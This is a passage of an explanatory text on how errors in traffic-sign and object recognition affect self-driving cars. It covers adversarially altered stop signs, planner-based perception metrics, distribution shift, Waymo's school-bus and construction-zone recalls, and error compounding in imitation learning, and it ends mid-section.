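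The independence assumption is more harmful when the system has to give the planner a probability. Suppose five pictures each leave a 20% chance that a dirty sign is a stop sign. Multiplying the five chances gives 0.032%, so a planner that stops only when the chance is at least 1% drives past. If the same dirt caused the doubt in all five pictures, the chance is still about 20%. In the same experiment, multiplying the error probabilities made the system overconfident at almost every level of stated certainty. A better method took into account how far the ten readings agreed and the stated certainty of each. In 65.9% of cases, it could put the chance of a wrong reading at no more than 0.72%, with 99.9% statistical confidence. That is just low enough for the same planner to drive past a sign that the system reads as something other than a stop sign. The bound was higher in the remaining cases.

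### A map as a second source

A map can help more than a sixteenth picture because its errors have different causes from the recogniser's. Suppose that one sign in ten is a stop sign, as in the earlier examples, and that the recogniser gives a dirty sign a 0.5% chance of being a stop sign. With only that estimate, the planner would drive past. Now suppose the map lists a stop sign at that spot, and such entries are right 95% of the time. The picture lowered the odds of a stop sign from 1 to 9 to 1 to 199, a factor of about 22. The map's 95% is odds of 19 to 1, and lowering those by the same factor leaves a probability of about 46%, so the planner stops.

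The same arithmetic shows how an outdated map can do harm. If workers have replaced the stop sign with a give-way sign, the recogniser must assign a stop sign a probability below about 0.006% before the car will drive on. No test set is large enough to check probabilities that small. The calculation also assumes that map errors and camera errors are independent, which roadworks can make false. A temporary stop sign is missing from the map, and it may also be hard to recognise because it is dirty, crooked or half hidden behind a barrier.

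### Altered signs and the memory of production cars

Some shared causes of error are deliberate. In 2018 Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues showed that physically altered stop signs could fool research networks from a range of distances and angles. The result became a standard example of how fragile neural networks are. A critique, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), argues that a self-driving car must cope with missed signs anyway. Wind blows stop signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. By this argument, a network that resists tiny alterations but reads ordinary signs less well isn't obviously an improvement.

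The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the rest of the car copes. Wang and colleagues tested this in simulation in 2023. They filmed printed altered signs outdoors at distances from 45 metres down to 4, measured how often four research detectors found them at each distance, and fed misses at those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The alterations hid the sign in about 45% of pictures on average, and the most effective one hid it in 71%. Yet wherever the car stopped reliably at ordinary signs, it also stopped at every altered one. The tracker had always registered the sign before the last point at which the car could brake in time. In one case at 30 mph, that point was about 15 metres from the sign, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the altered sign in 90% of pictures. *SoK* (2022) also attributed the small effect on driving in its simulations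 mainly to tracking.

The simulation dropped pictures at random within each distance band, which is close to assuming that errors are independent. A real alteration stays on the sign, so misses may cluster more than this, and clusters of misses make a tracker delete a sign. The protection also weakened when the same team designed alterations with the whole car in mind. The share of missed pictures rose only moderately, for example from 53% to 70% for one detector, but the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line rose from zero to around 70% on average. Tracker settings and braking also changed the outcome when the detector's error rates stayed the same. In one set of runs at 35 mph with an older alteration, a gently braking car crossed the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. With hard braking, it never crossed the line with either.

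*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; NDSS security conference 2025) tested altered signs on four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States. It tried three published kinds of alteration, each prepared with two research networks, on the stop signs or 25 mph limits that each car could read. This gave 30 combinations, each run three times. The alteration had no effect in 28 of them and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved stop-sign recognition in the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested the alterations mostly on other research networks.

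To find out why, the team showed each car an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars store a sign's type and location until they pass it, whereas an ordinary tracker keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most. This design suits the display, because a new speed limit applies from the sign onwards and the cars showed it only once they had reached the sign.

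Memory of this kind makes it harder to miss a sign but easier to register a false one. Divide the approach into m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and let x be the chance of an error in each. If the stretches are independent, then

chance of missing a real sign = xᵐ
chance of storing a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With five stretches and x = 0.5, the car misses a real sign 3.1% of the time but stores a false one 96.9% of the time. An average over pictures would give 50% for both. When Wang and colleagues applied a formula of this type to published methods of hiding a stop sign, the success rate of one method fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, and that of another fell from 87.1% to 45.1%.

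The same formulas apply to ordinary mistakes. If the recogniser overlooks a stop sign in 10% of stretches, a car with memory misses it once in 100,000 approaches. If the recogniser mistakes an advertisement for a stop sign in 1% of stretches, the car stores a false sign in 4.9% of approaches. This trade-off is good if a missed stop is a hundred times as bad as a false one, as in the earlier examples. It would be worse for speed limits, because a car that stores a false 80 in a 30 zone may keep driving too fast.

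Memory probably explains less of the gap between research networks and production cars than the formulas suggest. The car that did not retain signs resisted every alteration, and both successes were on a car that did retain them. Other differences, such as the networks themselves, must therefore matter too. The tests took place at 5 mph in good light on the roof of a car park and recorded only what appeared on the dashboard, so they don't show how a car that brakes for signs by itself would behave at normal speed.

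### Errors too small to lower the score

Conversely, recognition errors that look negligible can make the driving fail. The clearest demonstration concerns errors in detecting other vehicles, but the mechanism applies to any input a planner acts on. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) used two planners and five simulated tasks, such as overtaking a parked vehicle or turning left across oncoming traffic. They modelled the errors of BEVFusion, a strong detector that combines cameras with lidar (laser ranging), and tuned the car until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical errors per task.

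A search program then looked for rare errors. It first hid one nearby vehicle from the planner for an entire run, then shortened the time the vehicle was hidden as far as it could while still causing a collision. Next it tried random changes, restoring detections and adding small errors in position and heading. It kept a change if the nuScenes detection score went up and the car still crashed. This score is a standard measure from 0 to 1 that combines how reliably a detector finds objects with how accurately it gives their position, size, heading and speed.

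In the left turn, one missed detection and an average position error of 6 centimetres across the 389 correct detections were enough to cause a collision, with a perception score of 0.98. In the overtaking task, two misses and an average error of 21 centimetres caused a collision with a score of 0.94. Most of the error sequences scored above the 99th percentile of the real detector's results on recorded drives. When the car was following another vehicle in a lane, the search found collisions only with at least 63 misses, and the scores stayed below 0.82.

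An error of a few centimetres, like a small error near the 1% threshold, can change the planner's action, such as from waiting to turning. Timing also matters, and the errors in the study were concentrated in moments when the car was close to another vehicle. Some of them gradually shifted the tracked position in one direction. An average over the whole drive hides both patterns.

It is hard to say how often this would happen on a road. Sadeghi and colleagues found that the failures were isolated, in that small random changes to the errors usually prevented the collision while the perception score stayed high. But the error sequences were quite plausible under their statistical model of the detector, and they could not compute the total probability of all such failures. The 100 trouble-free samples don't establish the rate either, since a failure rate of 3% would still produce 100 clean runs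 about one time in 20. A safety engineer can reasonably use such a search to find weak points in a planner, but not to estimate an accident rate.

### Scoring perception by its effect on driving

If a car can crash despite a good perception score, an obvious remedy is to include the planner in the score. Other oddities in the standard scores also support this change. Hoss describes a perception system that detects only the rear end of a truck. Common matching rules can count this as both a missed truck and a false detection, although the rear end is the part that matters to the car behind.

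Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a score called planning KL divergence. They first trained a neural planner on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from Boston and Singapore. The planner receives a map and the objects of the past two seconds, and it gives a probability for each 30-centimetre square in which the car might be at quarter-second steps over the next four seconds. To score a detector, they run this planner twice on the same scene, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and add up the differences between the two forecasts:

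PKL = Σ_Δ D( P_Δ ‖ Q_Δ ), where D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

P_Δ is the forecast for a time Δ ahead given the true objects, and Q_Δ is the forecast given the detected ones. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two forecasts agree and grows as they differ more. Suppose the true objects lead to a 90% chance of driving on and a 10% chance of stopping. If the detector reports a car ahead that isn't there and the chances swap, the divergence is 1.76. If the detector misses a distant parked car and the chances become 88% and 12%, the divergence is 0.002. An ordinary detection score might count each mistake as one error.

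In tests on recorded scenes, the score penalised missed vehicles more heavily if they were close or fast, though nobody had programmed it to. Philion and colleagues also picked 75 scenes in which their score and the nuScenes score disagreed, and asked people on an online work platform which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous. Of the 730 answers, 79% agreed with their score. This is evidence that the score matches human intuition, which isn't quite the same as driving performance. Some comments suggested that not every participant had understood the task.

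Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that a large change of plan isn't necessarily a costly one. A car that makes a wide detour around a phantom traffic cone loses little, while a car that swerves slightly and hits a real cone has changed its plan less and done worse. Their framework works with the planner's own costs and benefits. Let a* be the best action given the true scene, a some alternative, and U the value the planner assigns to an action. The effect of a perception error on the choice between them is

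Δ(a) = [E_q U(a*) − E_q U(a)] − [E_p U(a*) − E_p U(a)]

where E_p is the average over the true state of the world and E_q the average over the perceived one. The score of the error is the lowest Δ(a) among all the alternatives.

They illustrate this with a cone on a road six metres wide. The cone stands two to three metres left of centre, clear of the car's path, but the perception system places it within a metre of the centre. Hitting a cone carries a penalty of 10 and an emergency stop a penalty of 5. Driving on is actually better than stopping by 5 but is worse by 5 in the perceived scene, so the error scores −10. If the system had instead placed the cone two to three metres right of centre, the position would have been wrong by about five metres, but the error would score zero because driving on would still carry no penalty.

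Missing a farther object can also be worse than missing a nearer one when errors are measured by planning costs. For a car that brakes gently and needs about 30 metres to stop, Li and Yang's score rated a missed obstacle at 30 metres as worse than one at 20, because the car would have hit the nearer obstacle even if it had detected it. Ten drivers compared 258 pairs of scenes on which the scores disagreed about which error was worse. They agreed with Li and Yang's score over the nuScenes score in 82% of cases, and over planning KL divergence in 61%.

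Li and Yang trained a detector for 15 passes through its data. Its nuScenes score, which measures much the same errors as the training loss, tended to rise until the end. Both planner-based scores stopped improving noticeably after about the seventh pass, and the final version was not among the best on either. Li and Yang suggest that the loss came to depend mostly on distant, difficult objects. If the planner-based scores are accurate, the second half of the training reduced the loss without making the car drive better.

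Other researchers leave the planner out and estimate danger by fixed rules. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply the criticality of each missed object by the likely severity of a collision. For vehicles on a collision course, criticality depends on the time to collision, TTC, in seconds:

C = 1 / (1 + e^{3(TTC − 2.5)})

This is about 0.99 at one second and 0.01 at four seconds. Severity comes from accident statistics, including pedestrians' chances of death at different ages and impact speeds. The worst miss counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, and the second worst counts four times as much. The final score also runs from 0 to 1 and includes a separate rating of lane detection.

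In 159 simulated scenarios, all with a collision, the average F1 score for objects was 0.974. (F1 is a common measure that combines missed and false detections.) The average safety score was only 0.552, which is labelled "bad" on its scale. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the safety score includes lane errors; for objects alone, it was 0.697. In one scene, the system failed to detect a vehicle approaching from the left. As the vehicle drew near, the object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The designers chose the numbers 16 and 4, and they leave traffic signs to future work. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes a related approach and rates each error by the effort a planner would need to avoid the resulting collision.

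### Do these scores predict driving better?

Few of these proposals came with evidence that the new score tracks driving more closely than the old ones. Schreier and colleagues tested this for two simple planner-based scores, and both did worse than the standard ones. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave 16 detectors. Each drove the same simulated car along 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic. They then compared each detector's scores with how well the car had driven. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation:

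| Score for the detector | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Precision weighted by heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Change in end point of planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The driving score combined the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Average precision, the most common detection score, summarises the trade-off between missed objects and false detections. The two scores based on planned paths came third and last. A version of average precision that gave more weight to nearby objects predicted collisions best, with a correlation of 0.955. Computing such scores took about four minutes, while driving the routes took three days per detector. Hoss cites this result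 as a reason not to rely on planner-based scores alone.

The finding suggests that a plain detection score can help predict driving performance, but it has limits. With only 16 detectors, an observed correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.62 to 0.95, so the ranking in the first column could easily be due to chance. Half of the detectors had completed only half their training, which widens the gap between good and bad ones, and wide gaps are easier to predict than the small differences between the best systems. The comparison also left out planning KL divergence and the planning-cost score, which was designed to fix a weakness of scores based on changes of path. The finding does not conflict with the results of Sadeghi and colleagues, because a score can rank detectors correctly on average and still miss the rare sequence of errors that ends in a crash.

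Schreier and colleagues used a single planner throughout, and they warn that others might respond to different features of the detected objects. This concern applies even more to scores calculated using a planner, and Li and Yang concede that their results hold only for the planner they used. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), two planners performed very differently even when given the true positions of all objects in view. PDM-Closed completed 89.7% of its 16-second drives without causing a collision, breaking a rule, stalling or leaving the road. Diffusion Planner completed only 56.8%, and its failures cannot have come from detection errors. The planners were then given the output of three detectors instead of the true positions. Improving the detectors made PDM-Closed drive better with all three, but Diffusion Planner with only two. A team that uses a planner to score its detectors therefore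 has to choose one similar to the planner in its car, and repeat the scoring whenever the car's planner changes.

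## When the road differs from the dataset

Every score described so far is an average over recorded or simulated situations. A car in service meets a different mix of situations, called its deployment distribution, so a recogniser with good scores can still do badly on the road. Engineers call the difference between the two mixes distribution shift.

Let P be the mix behind the dataset and Q the deployment distribution. Let ℓ be the penalty for the recogniser's output f(x) on a picture x whose correct answer is y. The risk is the average penalty over a mix:

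R_data = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)]
R_road = E_Q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

If ℓ is the cross-entropy, training lowers an estimate of R_data. A held-out test set also estimates R_data, because it comes from the same collection. The bound e ≤ L / ln 2 still holds on the road if L is the loss on pictures from the road, but those pictures have no labels, so L can't be calculated.

Even a small shift can add a lot of risk. Suppose 98% of what the car meets follows the dataset's mix and 2% does not. If no mistake carries a penalty above M, R_road can exceed R_data by up to 0.02 · M. If M is 1,000 units, that is 20 units per sign. A loss of 0.01 guaranteed an expected penalty of at most 14.4 units, so the unfamiliar 2% can add more than that limit.

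### Four kinds of shift

The simplest difference between the road and the dataset is a change in a sign's appearance. A stop sign at night, in rain or behind a branch still means stop, but it looks unlike the daylight photographs in the German benchmark. Deliberately altered signs are another example. These changes are difficult to handle partly because a low loss doesn't reveal which features the network relies on. In ordinary photographs, a stop sign is red, has eight sides and carries the word STOP, so a network that uses only the colour and a network that uses only the outline can both reach a very low loss. When snow covers the face of the sign but leaves the outline visible, only the network that uses the outline still recognises it.

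A change in appearance alone can raise the error rate more than a hundredfold, as happened when Sielemann's team switched their network from German photographs to computer-generated images. Such images may differ from photographs in ways that real road scenes don't, so the figure isn't an estimate of how much rain or darkness would raise the error rate.

The frequency of each sign can also change, even when the signs look the same as in training. Suppose 10% of the signs in the dataset are stop signs, and the recogniser gives a dirty sign a 0.5% chance of being one. In a residential district where half the signs are stop signs, the odds before looking at the picture are 1:1 instead of 1:9, which is nine times higher. The odds after looking rise by the same factor, from 1:199 to 9:199, which is a probability of about 4.3%. The planner with the 0.99% threshold should now stop. On a motorway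 where one sign in 1,000 is a stop sign, an estimate of 5% falls to about 0.05%.

This shift is the easiest to repair, because the team can correct the probabilities without retraining or labels from the new roads. Suppose tests show that the recogniser classifies 95% of stop signs and 2% of other signs as stop signs, and in the new district it classifies 30% of all signs as stop signs. The true share of stop signs there, s, must satisfy 0.95s + 0.02(1 − s) = 0.30, which gives s ≈ 30.1%. The method fails if the signs also look different in the new district, since the 95% and 2% rates would no longer be right.

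Some signs on the road are not in the class list. The 43 German classes, for example, do not include "ramp closed". Cross-entropy has no finite value for a picture of such a sign, because the network has no output for the correct class and so gives it zero probability. The network can still be confident in a wrong class, because softmax uses only the differences between scores. If 42 classes score −10 and one scores −2, every score is low and the picture may resemble nothing in the dataset. Softmax still gives the leading class a probability of 98.6%, the same as if the scores were 10 and 18.

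Finally, signs that look the same can require different behaviour. In the United States, a school bus has a stop sign on a folding arm, and drivers must stop while the arm is out and the red lights flash. Drivers don't have to stop for a stop sign printed on an advertisement. A speed-limit sign on a motorway ramp looks the same when workers have closed the ramp. If the software crops the sign out of the scene before passing it to the recogniser, the cropped image from an advertisement may be identical to one from a junction, so training on more cropped images won't help. A network that receives the whole scene can learn the difference, provided someone has labelled the scenes by what the driver must do.

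### Reweighting the pictures a team already has

The standard correction for a shifted mix is importance weighting, which counts each picture in proportion to how much more common its kind is on the road than in the dataset:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of picture x under P and Q. Suppose a test set has 900 daytime pictures with 9 errors and 100 night pictures with 10 errors. The plain error rate is 19 in 1,000, or 1.9%. If the car will drive at night half the time, each daytime picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, and each night picture gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted errors add up to 9 × 0.556 + 10 × 5 = 55, so the estimated error rate on the road is 5.5%, almost three times the plain rate.

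The weights make the estimate less certain, because a few pictures now carry most of it. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted pictures that would give the same precision is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which comes to 360 in this example, although the set has 1,000 pictures. If only 10 of the 1,000 showed night scenes, each would need a weight of 50, and n_eff would fall to about 40. With a true error rate of 10% at night, there is a 35% chance that the network would get all ten right. The team would then estimate about 0.5% for the road, when the true figure is 5.5%.

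The method fails if the dataset has no night pictures, because the weight would be 0.5 divided by zero and there would be no picture to apply it to. The data then determine only the daytime half of the risk. If the daytime error rate is 1%, the error rate on the road could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50.5%, depending on how the network performs at night. A team can narrow that range only with new pictures or with knowledge from elsewhere, for example that its camera works well at night.

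Engineers can use the same weights in training, by multiplying each picture's loss by its weight. This makes a difference when the network is too small to do well on every picture, so that improving on some means doing worse on others. It makes much less difference to a large network that can bring the loss on every training picture close to zero, because the total loss is then close to zero with or without the weights.

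Someone also has to supply the weights. In the example, a person decided that the difference between day and night matters and estimated how much the car would drive at night. Engineers can automate part of this work by training a second network to distinguish dataset pictures from an equal number of unlabelled road pictures. If the network gives a picture a probability s of coming from the road, then s/(1 − s) estimates its weight, so a picture with s = 0.8 would count four times. This method still assumes that a given picture requires the same response in the dataset and on the road, so it can't detect that the stop sign is now on an advertisement.

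### How Tesla's engineers collected hidden stop signs

Rare situations are often missing from a dataset because it is too small. If a kind of obstruction affects one sign in 100,000, a collection of 50,000 signs has about a 61% chance of containing no example. A fleet that passes ten million signs a day would see about 100 examples, but engineers would have to find them among the other 9,999,900 signs.

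Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described in a talk at the ScaledML conference in 2020 how his team did this for stop signs partly hidden by leaves. The team worked on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a news item about the talk, stop signs are harder than they seem because construction workers wave them, school buses carry them, and other signs sometimes accompany them.

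The engineers first realised that Autopilot had trouble with partly hidden stop signs. One clue was that the bounding boxes, the rectangles the software draws around detected objects, flickered. Flicker is useful evidence because it requires no labels. A real sign doesn't vanish and return several times a second, so at least some of the readings must be wrong. But flicker reveals only intermittent errors. It doesn't occur if the software misses a sign in every frame, or if it mistakes an advertisement for a stop sign in every frame.

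Next, the engineers used images they already had to train a model that detects partly hidden stop signs. They installed it on the cars with instructions to send back similar images. The cars returned tens of thousands, which made the model more accurate. The team then added the model to HydraNet, the software that combined the outputs of Autopilot's 48 neural networks into a single labelled view.

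The cars searched for examples, but people had to start and direct the search. Engineers attributed the flicker in the software's output to leaves rather than, say, a loose camera. They decided the problem was worth solving and picked the first examples, which determined what the cars would look for. They also had to decide how much of a sign must be covered before it counts as hidden.

Labelling is likely to take the most work in a search like this. Suppose one stop sign in 1,000 is partly hidden, and the search model flags 80% of the hidden signs and 1% of the clear ones. Then only about 7% of the flagged images show a hidden sign. To get 50,000 images of hidden signs, the team would have to sort about 675,000 flagged images, by hand or with a better model than the one in the car. The collection would also favour hidden signs like those in the first examples. If these were all summer photographs,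 the search might miss signs behind bare branches or snow.

The team has now deliberately made hidden signs far more common in the training data than on the road, and importance weighting can correct for this. If hidden signs make up 10% of the new collection but 0.1% of the road, each gets a weight of 0.01 when the team estimates overall risk. Weighting works here because the data now includes examples of hidden signs. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* gives no rate of missed signs before or after the change, so the talk is better evidence of how engineers can find a gap than of how much they closed it.

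### School buses that the cars had stopped for

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a more public record of problems on the road. When a manufacturer recalls vehicles in the United States, it files a report on the defect with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Waymo owns its cars and can fix most defects with a software update, so its recalls usually don't involve a trip to a garage.

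In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses. Media reports prompted a federal inquiry, which opened on 17 October, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

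In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the cars' behaviour to a decision to move out of the way, rather than a failure to recognise the stop sign on the bus's folding arm. The cars had already stopped or were stopping for the bus when their software determined that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, so they moved on. Earlier versions also had features to avoid blocking such vehicles, but did not cause this behaviour. The problem began with a release of 20 August, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.

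Waymo therefore attributed the defect to prediction and to the decision to yield, and did not mention any failure to detect a stop arm. An update to one part of the software had changed the information that another part acted on, so the distribution shift was inside the car and not in the buses. Testing the new prediction method only on recorded traffic could easily miss this problem, because it lies in what the car does with the predictions.

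The first known case occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed an update that prioritises staying stopped for a bus over keeping out of the way. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 driving systems, on 10 December and reported 12 related citations and no collisions. Waymo considered the fix sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

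In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The agency has not yet determined their causes, so it has not attributed them to perception or planning. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

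Even if most of the incidents happened after the fix, it may have reduced their rate, since the period after it was much longer than the one before. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months. Suppose 40 of 100 incidents happened in those two months and the other 60 in eight months of school afterwards. The rate would have fallen from 20 a month to 7.5. But the fix was meant to keep cars stationary while the lights flash, and 7.5 incidents a month would mean it didn't do so reliably.

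On 28 January 2026, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into a Waymo car that struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The summary in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) doesn't assign a cause.

### Closed ramps and closed lanes

Failed recognition is among the causes given for Waymo's June 2026 recall, which covered 3,871 driving systems. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into planned motorway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo attributed the defect to a planning problem, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, "and/or" a perception problem, failing to recognise the construction zone. The report does not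 specify which incidents had which cause.

Even "did not recognize" could mean several things. The software may have missed the closure signs in the camera image, found them but put them in the wrong class, or classified them correctly but failed to associate them with the ramp ahead. Each failure would need a different fix, and more training pictures of closure signs would help with only some of them.

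Waymo's remedy addressed several parts of the system. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff help more. Advance information about closures serves as a second source, like the map described earlier, and slowing down for a possible construction zone resembles stopping for a 1% chance of a stop sign.

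According to NHTSA (2026), a recall filed in May concerned Waymo cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might not be able to cross. This description suggests that the fault was in the planner, which determines how the car responds, rather than in detection.

Waymo resumed motorway driving on 25 June and finished installing the construction-zone update on 29 June, but the incidents returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back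 traffic on a motorway in San Francisco.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's motorways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated entries into active construction zones, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume service. It also stopped motorway driving in its other markets, although the order applied only to California. This was the second such halt in the state in 2026, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

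*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports two more recalls, which Waymo filed on 19 November. The first covers cars that enter a closed motorway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo attributed this to unusual circumstances, reported no collisions or injuries, and was still working on a remedy. The second covers intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo completed an update for this on 6 November. A tracker that drops a hidden officer, as trackers drop hidden signs, could cause such a collision, but Waymo did not attribute either defect to perception or planning in its statement.

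Keeping the cars off motorways is a way of dealing with distribution shift. An automated car's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work, and removing motorways from that domain changes Q instead of the network. Importance weighting can't estimate the risk in situations that the data lack, but a company can stop sending cars into them. This makes the service less useful, and the method works only for situations that someone can describe beforehand. A ban on motorways is easy to enforce, but a car can obey a ban on closed lanes only if it solves the original problem of recognising them.

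Despite these recalls, Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers's article. In December 2025, the company said they had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

The safety record and the recalls can both be accurate, because the record averages over all driving and the recalls concern a small part of it. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance, one of them at a stopped school bus. A fleet that had five over the same distance, all at stopped school buses, would have 95% fewer serious crashes overall but five times as many at school buses. This example is hypothetical, and Waymo reported no collisions from its school-bus defect. Judging the defect still requires comparing the fleet with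 human drivers at school buses, and Waymo's Safety Board reviewed how often people pass them illegally before it decided on the 2025 recall.

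## When the car's actions change what it sees next

The deployment distribution depends on the car as well as on roads, weather and traffic, because the car's speed and position determine what its camera records next. Misreading one sign can therefore change the pictures the recogniser receives of the next sign.

Suppose again that the car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h and takes 20 pictures a second. If it reads the sign in time, it brakes gently over the last 28 metres and takes about 82 pictures in about four seconds. If it misses the sign, it covers the same distance in two seconds and takes 41, so the software has half as many pictures of whatever else is at the junction, such as a one-way sign or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. If it reads the sign late, 16 metres from the line, it has to brake hard. The nose of the car dips, the camera tilts, and even a slight delay takes the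 car past the line, where the next sign may be out of view. Careful drivers rarely end up in such positions, so a dataset they record contains few pictures like these.

A test on recorded images is an open-loop evaluation. It scores the system's outputs against recorded data, so the system's choices do not change what it sees next. In a closed-loop evaluation, the system drives, in simulation or on the road, and each choice affects the images that follow.

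### How far one error can spread

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this feedback can degrade performance. They studied imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recordings, but their argument also applies to a car that reads signs.

Suppose the car has a twin that is identical except that it reads every sign correctly. Both start the same trip of T steps, with one reading per step. The cost of a step now runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst possible outcome. Let ε be the recogniser's average error rate on the pictures along the twin's route. This is roughly its error rate on a test set recorded by good drivers.

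Until the car makes its first error, it does exactly what the twin does, and the two cameras record the same images. The chance that the first error comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the error rate at that step on the twin's route. After the error, the car could end up anywhere, so assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. At most T steps remain, which gives

extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ · T = T²ε

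because the T error rates average ε and so add up to Tε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 10. If each error affected only its own step, the limit would be Tε, or 0.1, so feedback can make the same error rate a hundred times as costly.

The extra cost reaches 10 only if all the errors fall on the first step. If an error is equally likely at every step and the car never recovers from it, the expected extra cost is about 4.9. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) that no better bound holds in general. They cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. With an error rate of 0.001, it makes about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps instead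 of 0.1.

The bound is high because it lets one misread sign spoil the rest of the trip, whereas a driver can usually recover. Ross and his co-authors prove a second bound that takes recovery into account. Suppose the car drives the first few steps and the twin then takes over. If the twin takes over one step later, the trip changes only if the car makes an error in that extra step, and the twin then has to deal with the consequences. Let u be the most that a single error can add to the cost of the trip when the twin drives from then on. Delaying the handover by one step then adds at most u times the chance of an error at that step. Delaying it step by step until the car drives the whole way gives

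extra cost ≤ u · T · ε′

where ε′ is the error rate in the situations that the car itself gets into. If each error adds at most 5 units and ε′ is 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.5, a twentieth of the first bound.

A recorded test set measures ε, but this bound uses ε′. If the recogniser does worse on pictures taken during hard braking or from beyond the stop line, so that ε′ is 0.02, the second bound is also 10. The value of u matters just as much. Reading a stop sign half a second late does little harm if the twin can still stop at the line. But if the car drives in front of a lorry, the twin may be unable to recover, and u can then be as large as T, which makes the second bound useless.

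In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra describe growth with T² as the standard view of learning from recordings, but question whether it is unavoidable. The derivation suggests one way to avoid it. Suppose a safety driver takes over soon after the first error and limits the total damage to 5 units. The chance of any error on the twin's route is at most 100 × 0.001, or 10%, so the expected extra damage is at most 0.5 units. This limit doesn't depend on how the recogniser performs off that route.

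### Collecting labels where the car goes

Since the second bound depends on the situations the car gets itself into, it makes sense to train the network on them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a procedure for this called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

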